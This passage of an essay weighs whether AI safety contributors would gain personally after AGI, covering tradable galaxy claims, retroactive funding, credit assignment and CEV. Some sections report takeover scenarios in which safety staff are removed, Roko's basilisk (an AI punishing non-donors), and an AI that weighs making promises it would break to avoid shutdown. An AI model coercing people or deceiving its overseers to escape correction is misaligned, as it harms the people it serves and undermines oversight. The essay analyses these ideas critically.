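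In the epilogue, people receive claims on resources in space and can sell them. A LessWrong reader objected that the rich would buy up the claims, so whoever was wealthy when AGI arrived would permanently remain at the top. The reader would still be grateful for this future and thought it better than at least 95% of the likely alternatives, but disagreed that a permanent underclass is tolerable as long as it is rich by today's standards.

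Their example was Russia after the Soviet Union, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control within a decade. They proposed banning the sale of claims, or distributing the resources in stages so that nobody could secure a permanent lead at the start. Other readers pointed out that with staged distribution, people could copy themselves to collect more in each round.

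A different commenter doubted that the rich could afford to buy many claims, but that depends on when the sales take place. One LessWrong estimate divides the world's assets, about $500 trillion, by 20 billion reachable galaxies and gets a price of $25,000 for an average galaxy. An equal share would be two and a half galaxies per person. If the claims went on sale today, buyers could offer everyone $6,250 for their share, or $50 trillion in total, a tenth of all assets. Roughly three billion people own less than $10,000, and many of them would probably accept. If the sales came later, someone already receiving $1.6 million a year would have no reason to sell at that price, although the rich would also have more to offer by then.

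Distant property also needs guarding. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if an aggressor conquered a galaxy, neighbouring galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years. The paper proposes sending AI surveillance with every spacecraft. Without something like that, a claim to a faraway galaxy is worth very little, even if courts on Earth still recognise it.

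The dispute also matters before the transition. If people expect their wealth at AGI to fix their rank forever, they have a strong reason to acquire as much as they can and to resist any safety measure that might delay a payout. *AI 2040* recognises this danger. Tradable claims on the galaxies make it worse, because they raise the value of being rich when AGI arrives.

### What each outcome means for a contributor

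The table compares three people. The first is a safety researcher with shares in an AI company. The second gave money or time to safety and has no shares. The third works in sales at the researcher's company and has the same number of shares.

| Outcome | Safety researcher with shares | Donor or campaigner without shares | Salesperson with shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over | Shares worthless, may die | May die | Shares worthless, may die |
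| Equal division | Same as everyone | Same as everyone | Same as everyone |
| Property continues | Very rich | Slightly poorer for having given | Very rich |
| A few people seize control | Depends on the winners | Depends on the winners | Depends on the winners |

The researcher and the salesperson do equally well in the first three rows. Differences between people come only from what they own and any deliberate reward for having helped.

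If a few people seize control, personal connections could matter more than shares, and a researcher who knows the winners might get a comfortable position. But Alexander's account of how a takeover would work suggests that a would-be ruler would have to remove safety staff first. Unlike salespeople, they understand how the AI was trained and are among the most likely to notice tampering. Campaigners who publicly opposed the winners could also be in trouble, especially if the new rulers have an AI that can read everything they ever wrote.

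### How much a larger fortune adds

If everyone is rich and long-lived, more money may make little difference. *If the stars were given out today* divides the stars among people according to their present wealth, first counting all the galaxies that life from Earth could reach, then only the Milky Way.

| Wealth today | Stars per person, all reachable galaxies | Stars per person, Milky Way only |
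|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 3.2 billion | 0.16 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 74 billion | 3.7 |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 600 billion | 30 |
| Over $1 million | 7.9 trillion | 400 |

Even 0.16 of a star like the sun gives off about three trillion times as much power as humanity uses today, which would probably be enough to meet any personal need.

The critic of *AI 2040* disagreed, because how long a mind can run ultimately depends on usable energy. Someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. That difference matters to a person who values the trillionth year of life as much as the next one, but it is worth almost nothing today to anyone who discounts the future even slightly.

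Some things will stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. Alexander mentions land on Earth and authentic objects from before the transition. Wealth can also buy political influence, which might matter a great deal to a contributor who wants to help shape what happens next, but is less useful to someone who cares only about their own comfort.

A rough calculation compares these possibilities with the safety gain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the transition goes well and the contributor lives to see it, and a 10% chance that property then lasts (both figures are invented). If the extra wealth makes the rest of that person's life 1% better, it is worth about as much to them as removing 500 micromorts. A career that averts 30 microdooms removes 27 micromorts. The two gains would be equal if the wealth improved life by only 0.054%. The comparison doesn't depend on how long people live,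 because both gains are fractions of the same future life.

How much the extra wealth is worth depends on how wellbeing rises with income. Suppose everybody receives $1.6 million a year and the contributor's shares raise the contributor's income to $16 million. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, and a life on $500 a year is barely worth living, the extra money makes the contributor's life about 29% better. The shares are then worth hundreds of times as much to the contributor as the safety gain.

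If wellbeing has a ceiling, the answer can reverse. In Growiec and Prettner's model, people today are 99.5% of the way to that ceiling. If the remaining gap halves whenever income doubles, raising everyone's income from $50,000 to $1.6 million shrinks the gap to 0.016%. Extra wealth could then add no more than that to anyone's wellbeing, so the shares would be worth less to their owner than the 27 micromorts.

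Either way, only some contributors would have the shares. The donor who paid $150,000 for a year of a researcher's work got only $27 worth of personal safety. At $25,000 per galaxy, the same money would buy claims to six galaxies, if anyone honoured them. A selfish person who believed that property would last would do better to spend the money on shares, or to take a job in an AI company's sales department.

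## Whether contributors would be rewarded afterwards

Shares in AI companies enrich their owners whatever those owners did about safety, so somebody would have to decide separately to reward safety work. On LessWrong in 2009, a participant in the thread on existential risk proposed that people who reduced the risk arrange in advance for a later society to repay them, with enough extra to compensate for the wait that each would consider themselves better off. The participant compared this to a financial instrument. The arrangement could work only for people who were around to collect, either because safe superintelligence arrived in their lifetimes or because cryonics had preserved them until it did.

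The reward would have to be large. Suppose a contributor gives up $100,000 today, discounts the future at 3% a year, and sees a 1% chance of payment in 15 years. To break even on average, the contributor needs a promised reward of

$100,000 × 1.03¹⁵ / 0.01 ≈ $15.6 million

Paying 10,000 contributors $15.6 million each would cost $156 billion, or about $20 for every person alive today. In a future like the one in *AI 2040*, where people receive $1.6 million a year, hardly anyone would notice the $20.

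One participant in the thread objected that it would be very difficult to tell who had helped, and that few people would take the promise seriously because it could motivate them only as far as they believed such a future was likely. Another called the chance of a reward "very small", because people would have to survive and a group would have to hold power that believed in rewarding and punishing people for their past actions, or had bound itself to do so.

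One respondent joked that a big enough promised reward could make up for any odds, however low. That is true only if there is no limit to how good a reward can be. A one-in-a-million chance of a reward that doubled the value of someone's life after the transition would be worth no more to them than removing a one-in-a-million risk of death (one micromort).

Another participant asked what anyone could want beyond immortality, permanent bliss and any virtual experience they could imagine. Free riders would have those too, so a reward would have to be something scarce, such as honour or land on Earth.

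### What has to go right

Five things have to happen for a promised reward to motivate a contributor and then reach them. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Condition | Chance if the earlier ones hold | Chance that all hold so far |
|---|---|---|
| The transition goes well and the contributor lives to see it | 50% | 50% |
| Somebody has the resources to pay | 80% | 40% |
| They are willing to pay | 5% | 2% |
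| They correctly identify the contributor | 50% | 1% |
| The contributor believed beforehand that they would pay | 10% | 0.1% |

The last row matters only for motivation. A surprise reward is worth as much to the recipient as an expected one, so the chance of ending up better off is 1% in this example.

Even a 1% chance of a reward could be worth more to a contributor than the safety they gain from the work. If the reward makes the rest of their life 1% better, that chance is worth as much as removing 100 micromorts, while a career that averts 30 microdooms removes 27. But the result is very sensitive to the third row, the chance that anyone is willing to pay. If that is 0.1% instead of 5%, the prospect of a reward is worth only 2 micromorts.

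History offers little guidance on whether people would be willing to reward contributors. Governments pay pensions to soldiers, but people who prevent a disaster attract less public attention because nothing happened. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm, and he may have prevented a nuclear war. His superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork. Decades later, private groups gave him prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Few people would have a stronger case for a reward, since the danger was plain and one man had made the decision.

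The conditions also affect each other. A participant in 2009 suggested that promises of reward should be more common in good futures than in bad ones, because they would have helped to overcome free riding. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 possible futures contain a believable promise, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. Then 505 of the 1,000 turn out well, and 30 of those (5.9%) contain the promise, compared with 5% of all futures. The reasoning is sound, but the effect is small, and it applies only if people make the promise before the transition.

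### Working out who helped

*AI Alignment and Recognition*, a short LessWrong post, suggests that the fourth condition could be met because an aligned superintelligence could estimate fairly well how much difference each person had made. People who now feel overlooked would then eventually get the recognition they deserve.

A superintelligence could find out things that no prize committee could. It might read every email and draft and work out which conversation led an engineer to check for a flaw. But dividing the credit also requires a rule, and the facts don't determine which rule to use.

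Suppose Ana discovers a fatal flaw in an AI system, and Ben and Chloe independently invent the same fix. Humanity survives if someone finds the flaw and someone fixes it. The table shows three ways to divide the credit.

| Rule | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would have been lost without this person | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Shapley value | 67% | 17% | 17% |

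The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average of what each person adds on joining, taken over every possible order in which the three could join. Ben adds something only if he joins after Ana and before Chloe, which happens in one order out of six. Under the first rule, Ben and Chloe get nothing because each made the other unnecessary, though humanity would have died if neither had contributed. A superintelligence could know everything about this case and still need people to tell it which division they considered fair.

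If humanity survives, it would very probably have survived without any particular contributor. A society that rewarded only decisive actions would therefore reward almost no one, and the few it did reward would owe this largely to luck. It could instead reward people for what their work could reasonably have been expected to achieve, but then it would also have to reward sensible projects that failed.

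It is also hard to decide how indirect a contribution can be and still deserve a reward. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) says he began thinking about his proposal for superintelligence after reading Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, and jokes that people should blame the next billion years on Egan. He adds that a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could have an equally large effect. Few people would think the bird deserved a reward. Egan's case is harder because he wrote the book, though presumably not to make AI safer.

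Recognition is much more likely than payment, because publishing a list of names costs almost nothing. Some contributors would value it. The 2009 participant who worried about ostracism objected in particular to getting no acknowledgement for working to save everyone. But recognition wouldn't make up for $100,000 in lost pay, and an honest estimate of their impact could be unwelcome to people who learned that their work had changed nothing or had made AI more dangerous.

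Paying contributors by impact would also disappoint most of them. If a $156 billion fund were split among 10,000 people according to the 2023 Pareto model, the top 1,000 would get an average of $140 million each. The other 9,000 would average about $1.7 million, roughly a ninth of the $15.6 million that would make the sacrifice worthwhile in the earlier example.

### Whether the builders deserve more

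In the same 2004 essay, Yudkowsky argues that the people who build a superintelligence should get no special say in what it does. He proposes that it follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it is inside, but it is in box B. A helpful friend who knew this would find a way to get Fred the diamond. The AI would work out everyone's wishes in a similar way and act where they agreed.

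Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), starts from all living people and gives the programmers, whom he calls "ordinary shmucks", no more influence than anyone else. One reason is to avoid giving people a motive to fight over who builds the AI. He also imagines that the programmers belong to al-Qaeda. You couldn't persuade them to favour you personally, but you would want them to consult all of humanity, and Yudkowsky thinks you should follow the rule you want your enemies to follow. A safety researcher who claims extra influence for having helped would therefore have to accept the same claim from helpers they feared.

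An equal say in the decision doesn't require equal shares afterwards. If people would want to reward contributors once they understood what had happened, an AI following CEV could reward them. But nothing in the proposal guarantees this, and the beneficiaries would be a tiny minority. Yudkowsky also suggested that the AI should need wider agreement to bring about something specific than to prevent something, though he already had doubts about building that rule in from the start. The rule would make payments to a few thousand named people harder to approve.

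Contributors who die early would have even less of a claim. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the proposal, discusses I. J. Good, a mathematician who wrote about superintelligence in the 1960s and died in 2009. It leaves him and everyone else who has died out of the starting group because the living are a simpler group to agree on, though the living could still choose to include him.

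The article does give contributors one special power, as a safeguard in case most people turn out to be selfish even when well informed. Its example is a world where 90% of humanity would happily own artificial people as slaves. The AI first works out what everyone would want. Then it works out what the contributors would want, weighting each by their contribution, and they vote yes or no on the first result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of anyone's thinking that would ignore other people's welfare if given unchecked power. The contributors vote on that version too, and if they also reject it, the AI shuts down.

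This vote is worth very little as a reward. The contributors can't amend the plan, and the AI ignores any wish to hold out for something better, so nobody can demand a galaxy in return for voting yes. Weighting the votes also brings back the problem of how to assign credit. Arbital suggests weighting them by some mix of what people achieved, what they could reasonably have expected to achieve, and how much they did compared with what they could have done. By the last measure, a nurse who gave half her savings could get more weight than a billionaire who gave 1% of his.

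A commenter under the article argued that giving everyone equal weight could cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. To secure cooperation, it would be more natural to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to act on their own. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. The employees of a 5,000-person AI company, for example, would together have less than 0.0001% of the total. The commenter accepted that enormous wealth would satisfy people who only want a happy, normal life. But many people also care about how the rest of the world turns out, and their wishes will conflict no matter how much wealth there is.

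*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) describes the same danger. If joint ownership of an AI isn't attractive enough to each party, they may build separate machines that compete with each other. The paper adds that difficult bargaining makes talks more likely to fail. That is a point in favour of equal weight, since one vote per person is about the simplest rule possible.

One LessWrong reader thought that people could most easily agree to give everyone equal weight, and that bargaining over anything more complicated might set off a race to build the AI first. Another expected a few powerful people to improvise a deal among themselves, and knew of no negotiation that had ended with everyone in the world counting equally. The second reader is probably right about what would happen, because those few people could reach a deal without asking anyone else, though equal weight may still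 be the safest rule.

Neither approach would benefit an ordinary contributor much. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* proposes consulting a small group, such as Nobel laureates, and assumes that choosing the programmers would seem too arbitrary to win support. One commenter said he would refuse to work on a version that consulted only the programmers, and expected it to lose its staff and funding. Another concluded that the bargaining would end with the AI serving its builder and everyone who could have stopped the builder.

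On that reasoning, influence goes to people who can obstruct the project, whether or not they helped make it safe. A president or a chip manufacturer could stop an AI company, but a replaceable safety researcher can't. Nor can a donor who gave everything ten years ago, though one who hasn't yet paid can at least attach conditions.

Bargaining could reward people for wanting to do harm. Thomas Cederborg, cited on Arbital, warns about negotiations in which a randomly chosen person decides everything if talks fail. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell that is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, a 1% chance of hell slightly outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so they would hand over everything to avoid the draw. Contributors have no such leverage, because they can't withhold work they have already done.

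### Paying for results before superintelligence

A contributor could be paid much sooner through retroactive funding, in which a funder pays for work after it has proved valuable. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed early versions of the idea. Researchers need money before they have results, and *Chaining Retroactive Funders* describes investors who provide it in return for a share of the later payment.

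Suppose a project costs $1 million and a charitable funder estimates that it has a 10% chance of success. The funder would have to fund ten such projects, on average, to get one success, so it could pay up to $10 million for a project that has already succeeded. An investor familiar with the team puts the chance at 20%. If the funder would pay the full $10 million, the investor can expect an average return of $2 million on a $1 million stake, and the researcher can use that stake to start work.

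A reward paid by an existing funder before the transition avoids some of the biggest doubts about a reward paid afterwards. The funder is a known organisation that already has money, and it can pay while courts and banks still work, so the contributor doesn't have to guess whether property rights will survive. But somebody still has to judge the work, and it may not be clear that alignment research was good until a superintelligence behaves well.

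The wait discourages investors. Someone who can earn 30% a year elsewhere needs ten times their money back after about nine years, or 51 times after fifteen. The proposed solution is a chain of funders. The first buys the rights to a paper's rewards after two or three years, when it is clear that other researchers are using the paper. A later funder buys the rights from the first, and the last pays only if it becomes very rich. For instance, an AI company could promise part of its profits from a safe superintelligence. If one project in five turns out to be worthless while a funder holds the rights, the next funder has to pay at least 25% more for the other four to cover the loss, rather than the 20% the post suggests.

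An organiser of one such scheme suggested paying when humanity had survived another year, when it had survived AGI, and when it had lived with AGI for a year. These milestones are easy to check, but reaching them doesn't prove who helped. If everyone who had held a safety job received $1 million once humanity survived AGI, people would have a strong reason to get such a job but almost no selfish reason to do it well. A worker who cut the risk of doom by 30 in a million (30 microdooms) would raise their own expected prize by only $30.

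The organiser spent about two years trying to start the scheme. Some people who distributed grants for larger donors were interested, but after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had funded a lot of AI safety work, nobody would promise to pay for results. Funders hesitate to make such promises because they might pay for work that would have happened anyway. Investors and researchers won't act on a promise unless they are confident that the money will come.

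*Retro funder profile and Manifund team recs ACX Grants 2024* lists five funders that planned to award retroactive prizes after one year, in a round of more than 50 proposals in biotechnology, AI alignment and other fields. The five, which included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, together gave away roughly $5 million to $33 million a year. Investors would receive their winnings in charitable dollars, which they could give away but not spend on themselves, so a selfish investor had no reason to take part.

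Interest has since faded. When a founder of Manifund, the platform that hosted the round, proposed a session on these markets at a conference about life after AGI, nobody signed up, although Christiano was one of the speakers. One reason may be that funders can reward good work more simply, by giving a large grant to an organisation with a strong record and letting it choose what to do next. This doesn't require investors, certificates or a formal estimate of impact.

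Paying for results can also encourage dangerous projects. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* explains that an investor can profit if a project does good but loses only the investment if it does harm. Suppose a $1 million project has a 20% chance of doing $10 million of good, a 20% chance of doing $50 million of harm and a 60% chance of having no effect. On average, it does $8 million of net harm. If a funder pays $10 million for success and charges nothing for harm, the investor still makes an average profit of $1 million.

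One remedy is for funders to pay no more than the project seemed worth at the start, given its risks. A critic replied that that value is often extremely hard to judge, and asked whether founding OpenAI or Anthropic had looked beneficial beforehand. People still disagree about both. The remedy should work better for narrow projects, such as a test for a known flaw, than for starting an organisation that could change the whole field.

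### Threats, promises and Roko's basilisk

In a July 2010 LessWrong post, Roko, who had named the altruist's burden, suggested that a future superintelligence built to help humanity might punish anyone who had known about existential risk without giving all their spare income to reducing it. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, which such an AI would have reason to want. Others later called the idea Roko's basilisk, after the mythical creature that kills with a glance. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject on LessWrong for about five years, which made it much more famous.

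The idea that an AI would punish people for giving too little fails because, once the AI exists, nobody can change what they gave in 2010. Punishing them would use up resources and harm the people the AI was meant to help, for no gain.

People in 2010 couldn't inspect an AI that didn't exist, so they couldn't know whether it would always carry out its threats, even if a defender supposes that it would. Its later behaviour therefore made no difference to their donations. The AI would also have no reason to threaten someone who refuses to give in to such threats.

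Part of the same objection applies to promises of reward. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes an AI that wants to make paperclips and whose programmers can still turn it off. The AI considers promising to look after them, but realises that it would break the promise once it no longer feared being turned off, and that the programmers would probably expect this.

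The AI solves the problem by changing its goals. It first gives equal weight to paperclips and the programmers' wishes, and later a third each to paperclips, the programmers and human flourishing. It also makes the algorithm behind its goals much easier for people to understand. These changes make its commitment believable, because the AI now wants to do what it would otherwise have had to promise. But the new goals may not last. Later in the story by Miller and colleagues, thousands of AIs compete for limited resources, and the survivors end up with goals suited almost entirely to survival.

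People can have better reasons to pay. They might feel grateful, or ashamed to break their word, and a reward would cost each of them little. Few people give away all their spare income, so a punishment like the one Roko imagined would fall on most of those who had known about the danger. It is hard to see why they would agree to that. They could more easily agree to spend $20 each on rewarding those who helped.

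Society may lose its practical reason to reward AI safety researchers once their work succeeds completely. A country that expects more wars has a reason to treat its veterans well, because it will need new recruits. If superintelligence can handle every later danger, nobody will need human safety researchers again, and any reward will depend on gratitude or an earlier commitment.

A donor could commit now to rewarding contributors by putting $100 million in a trust for them. People could check that the money existed, and the donor couldn't take it back. The reward would still depend on the trustees deciding who had helped and on courts enforcing the trust after the transition. A donor who mainly wanted to reduce the risk would probably do better to spend the money now, since $100 million would pay for about 670 years of research at $150,000 a year.
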